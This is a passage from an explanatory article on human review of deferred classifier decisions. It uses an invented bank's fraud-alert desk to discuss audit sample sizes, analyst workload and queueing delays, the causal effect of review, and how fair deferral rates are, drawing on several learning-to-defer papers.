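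Google's Indian program shows how long this can take without separate samples. Brant and colleagues report random samples of about 400 images a quarter across all uses of the software. Their 4,537 photographs cover four and a half years and 45 sites, an average of about 100 per site. At that rate, an average site would need more than two and a half years to reach 59 photographs, even counting those the software had rejected. The samples were large enough to measure the program's overall accuracy but included too few photographs from each site to find one bad site quickly.

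Finding a single mistake doesn't establish that the error rate is 5%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would still have about a 45% chance of containing at least one. The bank could treat a mistake as a reason to audit more alerts, or start with a sample large enough to distinguish the two rates. With 181 audits and an alarm at five or more mistakes, it would detect a 5% error rate 95% of the time, and if the true rate were 1%, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. But 181 audits would cover well over half of the subsidiary's automatic decisions in a month, so the bank may prefer to spread them over several months and accept that it will find the gap later.

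## Measuring the work that deferral creates

Audits and extra labels take up the time of the same analysts who decide the deferred alerts, so the invented bank needs to know how long each kind of deferral keeps them busy. Suppose a policy deferral takes 4 minutes, a novelty deferral 20, and an instability or low-confidence deferral 10. First-match attribution, with policy first and then novelty, instability and low confidence, gives these totals for the month:

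| Cause | Deferrals | Minutes each | Total minutes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 690 | 4 | 2,760 | 12% |
| Novelty | 650 | 20 | 13,000 | 58% |
| Instability | 270 | 10 | 2,700 | 12% |
| Low confidence | 390 | 10 | 3,900 | 17% |
| All | 2,000 | | 22,360 | |

Policy rules account for 35% of the deferrals but only 12% of the review time. The subsidiary produces 10% of the bank's alerts, but its 700 deferrals take 57% of the review time, about 213 hours. Head office has the same number of deferrals, but they take less than half as long to review because only 30 are novelty deferrals.

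Like the counts, these totals depend on the order of the causes. If low confidence came first, followed by instability, novelty and policy, the month's total would be 18,060 minutes for the same work. The bank should therefore time each alert and average the results by trigger set. It needs to record when the alert joined the queue, when an analyst opened it, and when the analyst decided it. The time before opening is waiting, and the time from opening to decision is work. For staffing, the mean matters more than the median, because a few long investigations can account for much of a month's work.

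### How waiting grows with load

Load is the amount of review work divided by the time available for it. In the simplest textbook queue, one analyst takes alerts in order, alerts arrive at random, and review times vary widely (they follow an exponential distribution). If $\rho$ is the load and $s$ is the average review time, the average wait before an analyst opens an alert is

$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,s$$

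The wait is 4 review times at 80% load and 19 at 95%. Several analysts sharing one queue have shorter waits, but these also climb steeply:

| Load | Wait with one analyst | Wait with three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 review time | 0.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.0 |

Suppose the invented bank has three analysts with 466 hours a month between them. Its 373 hours of reviews put the load at 80%, and the average wait is about 12 minutes. Another 210 novelty alerts, a rise of roughly 10% in deferrals, would raise the load to 95% and the wait to about 73 minutes, six times as long. Real waits would be longer, since alerts come in bursts and some arrive at night.

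*Chow's rule* treats the cost of a referral, $d$, as fixed, which is a poor approximation when reviewers are busy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review center with several experts and gives each escalated case a fixed review cost plus a delay cost that grows with the queue. On this view, $d$ should be higher on busy days, and the score threshold, $1-d$, should be lower.

Long queues may also change how people review. In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent checking an AI draft delays the tasks behind it, so reviewers become choosier about which drafts to check as the queue grows. If the bank's analysts respond similarly, they will spend fewer minutes per alert in busy weeks, and a manager could mistake hurried reviews for efficiency. A second reviewer could check a random sample of alerts from busy and quiet weeks to see whether the error rate differs.

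### The burden on analysts and the burden on customers

Deferral creates work for analysts and makes customers wait for the result. Those customers may also have to send documents or answer questions that other customers never get. The causes of deferral that take most of the analysts' time are not necessarily the ones that delay customers.

Suppose most deferrals at the invented bank last five hours on average, because the desk closes at night, while policy deferrals last two days because the rules require a document from the customer. Multiplying these times by the first-match counts gives this comparison:

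| Context | Share of alerts | Analysts' hours | Share | Customers' hours of delay | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | 70% | 101 | 27% | 12,530 | 32% |
| Branches | 20% | 59 | 16% | 21,920 | 55% |
| Subsidiary | 10% | 213 | 57% | 5,220 | 13% |

A bank that wants to save analysts' time should start with the subsidiary's novelty deferrals. To reduce customers' delays, it should start with the document rule, which affects branch customers most. Their delay averages 11 hours per alert, counting alerts with no deferral as zero, compared with about 5 hours at the subsidiary.

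The bank should record the minutes analysts spend by context and cause, how many cases each analyst handles in a shift, and how the error rate changes as the shift goes on. For customers, it should record the length of each delay, blocked payments and requests for documents. It also needs the deferral rate among harmless alerts alone, since people who did nothing wrong have the best reason to object. Audits of automatic decisions can supply the missing labels for that calculation.

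It is also important to count customers as well as alerts. The café owner who deposits cash every evening could have 25 deferrals in a month, and a log of separate alerts wouldn't show that they all involved the same person.

### Deferral with a limited number of analysts

Most early methods for learning to defer were designed to assign each case to the best decision-maker, without limiting how many cases anyone received. If one analyst were better than the classifier and all her colleagues, such a method would send her every case.

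*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud detection system that combines a classifier, a second model that estimates how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly, and an optimizer that assigns a batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. The second model needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is about what a bank would have on file. Across scenarios with teams of nine simulated analysts, misclassification costs were 8.4% lower on average than with the comparison methods.

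They also argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training lets the classifier get worse at cases it would normally defer, and if half the team is off sick, it may have to classify those cases anyway. The objection is convincing for any desk whose staffing varies. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the classifier unchanged and training a separate score. A team can then change the deferral rate by moving the score's threshold, without retraining.

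A capacity limit still doesn't account for how a person's accuracy changes between the first case of the day and the fortieth. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that takes into account how many cases the person has already handled. In one simulated session, a person starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% after the first 5% of a full workload, and then declines toward 70%. Because each deferral affects the person's accuracy on later ones, the system learns when to save their attention for harder cases.

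FALCON did better than earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets, but the people were simulated with the kind of fatigue that FALCON was built to handle. The simulation also adds the same amount of fatigue for every case, which at the invented bank would make a 4-minute policy check as tiring as a 20-minute investigation. The paper cites a report of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day has 50. That report shows that the risk is real, but it doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. The bank has to measure that on its own analysts, preferably by assigning cases to different times of day at random so that late cases aren't also harder ones.

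### A test on 74,909 security alerts

Companies' security teams also get more alerts than they can review. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) tested three ways of choosing which alerts analysts should see, using 74,909 real alerts that analysts had labeled. About half were threats. To limit wasted time, the test allowed at most 10% of the selected alerts to be benign.

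The three methods were a reinforcement-learning policy, which learned from rewards for good choices; an isolation forest, which selected records that were easy to separate from the rest; and an autoencoder, which learned to reproduce benign alerts and selected alerts it reproduced badly. The alerts had only 503 distinct combinations of seven features, so Ghifiardi and Rachman ranked these combinations, or clusters, instead of individual alerts. When each method selected 32 clusters, the benign share was zero for reinforcement learning, 0.7% for the autoencoder and 4.1% for the isolation forest. The methods selected almost entirely different clusters, so using several could catch more threats.

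The results depended heavily on one feature, the category that the monitoring software gave each alert, which predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly (AUC 0.995). Without that feature, the benign share rose to 88% for the isolation forest and 87% for the autoencoder, much worse than picking alerts at random.

The reinforcement-learning policy did no better than chance at ranking individual alerts (AUC 0.488), and about half of its top 10,487 alerts were benign. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider only the cluster results valid, because tied scores distort the ranking of individual alerts. But the two results are hard to reconcile, since the policy's top clusters supposedly contain about 11,000 alerts, none of them benign.

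Even with a limit on the benign share, wasted work can grow with the number of alerts selected. At 10%, selecting 1,000 alerts allows 100 wasted reviews, and selecting 10,000 allows 1,000. The measure also doesn't account for how long each review takes or how many threats the analysts never see. A bank that adopts such a limit should also limit total review minutes and check the missed cases.

### Whether human review improved the decision

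The work may be worthwhile if analysts make better decisions than the classifier would have made. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find out. One is to compare the analysts' decisions with shadow predictions, as in the earlier check of the rule on public officials.

Without shadow predictions, a team can use regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Let $K$ be the score that decides deferral, with higher values meaning more doubt, and let $\kappa$ be its threshold. $T$ is 1 if the final decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The effect of review at the threshold is

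$$\tau=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

At the invented bank, analysts decide alerts that score just below 0.80 and the classifier decides those just above. Suppose the analysts' accuracy approaches 93% as scores rise toward 0.80, while the classifier's approaches 81% as scores fall toward it. The alerts on either side are nearly alike, so the difference of 12 percentage points estimates how much review improves accuracy. Both accuracy figures need labels from an independent reviewer, because analysts would be right by definition if their own decisions served as the true labels.

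The method assumes that the average accuracy of both the analysts and the classifier would change smoothly across the threshold. A second rule that starts at 0.80, such as a request for extra documents, would break this assumption. The estimate also applies only near the threshold, so a large benefit at 0.80 doesn't show that analysts do well on alerts that score 0.55, which may lack the information anyone would need to judge them correctly.

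Palomba and colleagues also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. A busy queue can violate this assumption. If lowering the threshold would free analysts to review the remaining alerts more carefully, the jump at 0.80 won't include that benefit.

The bank should measure the work that deferral creates separately for each cause, because each gate has its own cutoff. For novelty, it can compare alerts just inside and outside the distance limit, and for a value rule, payments just below and above the limit. Instability is harder to measure this way because 20 models can split in only a few ways, which leaves no cases very close to the cutoff. A rule about public officials either applies or doesn't, so the bank has to use shadow predictions instead. In every case, it should leave out alerts that another gate would defer anyway.

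Here are made-up results from shadow predictions for the 1,310 alerts that tripped only one gate. The third column is the number of mistakes analysts prevented minus the number they introduced.

| Only gate | Alerts | Net mistakes prevented | Analysts' hours | Prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 390 | 78 | 65 | 1.2 |
| Novelty | 190 | 19 | 63 | 0.3 |
| Instability | 90 | 27 | 15 | 1.8 |
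| Policy | 640 | 16 | 43 | 0.4 |

Reviews prevent an average of 0.75 mistakes per hour overall, but none of the four gates has a rate close to that. An hour spent on unstable alerts prevents six times as many mistakes as an hour spent on novel ones. The bank may still want to review novel alerts because their labels help it retrain the classifier, and some of the policy reviews may be mandatory.

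### What to tell the analysts

How well people review a case can depend on what they see on the screen. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred. They saw no information about the model for 20 photographs, a notice that it had deferred for another 20, its prediction for another 20, and both the notice and the prediction for the remaining 20.

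People were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred, and less accurate when they saw its prediction. The deferral message may have prompted them to look harder. The second result needs some caution, because the researchers had chosen photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time. Its predictions were no better than chance, so they could only distract. At the invented bank, where the classifier would be right on most deferred alerts, showing its answer might do less damage or even help, but it would still spoil the comparison with shadow predictions.

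Bondi and colleagues varied whether people knew about the deferral but did not vary whether they knew the reason for it. Knowing the reason could direct an analyst's attention, for example by prompting a search for unfamiliar details in a novel alert. It could also reveal how confident the classifier was. "Policy rule only" implies that the classifier was confident, so an analyst may approve the alert without reading it.

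The bank could test this by showing the reason on a random half of deferred alerts, then comparing accuracy and review times for each cause. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 93%, it would need about 1,350 alerts in each half for each cause. With 650 novelty deferrals a month, the test would take more than four months for novelty.

### Whether deferral rates should be equal across groups

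The case for equal rates is based on the burden on customers. Suppose two customers make equally harmless payments, but one waits two days because the bank has few records of people like her. She is delayed by a gap in the bank's data, and better average accuracy for her group doesn't make up for the delay.

The main argument against equal deferral rates is that they would make the classifier decide cases it is likely to get wrong. If the invented bank set every context's rate at 20%, the classifier would decide 500 more of the subsidiary's alerts each month. In the earlier retraining example, it would have got 171 of the subsidiary's 700 deferred alerts wrong. If the 500 were typical of those, equal rates would lead to about 122 more wrong answers a month about the customers the policy was supposed to help, and some of those answers would label harmless customers suspicious.

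*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) addresses the objection to unequal deferral rates. Its method minimizes errors while limiting the difference in outcomes between groups, the deferral rate in each group, and any loss of accuracy within a group. Also requiring similar deferral rates across groups raises the overall error rate.

Keeping outcomes similar across groups can require deferring a larger share of one group than of another. In one example, the share of people who qualify for a favorable decision from a bank differs by 30 percentage points between two groups, and the bank's classifier is wrong about 10% of each. To keep the gap in favorable decisions within 5 points without reducing accuracy, the bank must be allowed to defer at least 5.6% of the more qualified group, but need not defer anyone in the other.

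The method can also change the classifier's answers, which makes its fairness claims harder to assess. In another example, two groups start with approval rates of 30% and 70%. Deferring a tenth of the second group, all of whom the classifier would have approved, lowers its rate to 60%, and changing the classifier's answer from yes to no for another fifth lowers it to 40%. The gap is now 10 points, but this counts every deferred person as not approved. If reviewers approved them all, the gap would be 20 points. Yin and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets and left a study with human reviewers to future work.

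Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the operator set each group's rejection rate in advance. The rates can be equal, or higher for a disadvantaged group so that more of its members get human attention. This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to justify the rates. Abstention alone may not produce fair outcomes. In the *FairlyUncertain* benchmark (2024), abstaining lowered error rates, but the best methods on five of six fairness measures didn't abstain.

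More human attention helps only if the reviewers are good at the job. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, consider a team in which each reviewer is always right about one group and right only half the time about the other. If 80% of reviewers are biased against the same group and each case goes to a random reviewer, accuracy is 60% for that group and 90% for the other. They prove that training on these reviewers' decisions doesn't narrow the gap. With such a team, a higher deferral rate would expose the disadvantaged group to more bias, and the bank could pass that bias on to the classifier when it retrains.

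Whether a deferral is a burden depends on the setting. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tests models that predict whether a student will answer a mathematics question correctly and pass uncertain predictions to a teacher. When 20% of predictions were deferred overall, the rate ranged from 16% to 23% across four levels of student ability and was lowest for the weakest students. Mitton and colleagues consider this fair because the models don't send weak students to teachers by default. But if a deferral brings a teacher's help, the weakest students get that help least often.

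Equal deferral rates are the wrong target for a bank, because much of the unfairness comes from the delay, which the bank can shorten without having the classifier decide cases it can't classify reliably. The bank could hire more analysts who know the subsidiary's business, move customers who have already been delayed several times to the front of the queue, and compare waiting times for harmless alerts across groups.

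The bank should also judge the gap from each cause separately, which most abstention methods don't allow. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* criticizes them for not distinguishing a model's uncertainty from evidence that no fair automatic decision is possible. If a written rule causes the gap, the rule's owner should have to justify the extra delay for that group. If missing data causes it, the bank should set a date for fixing the data, because customers can't fix it themselves.
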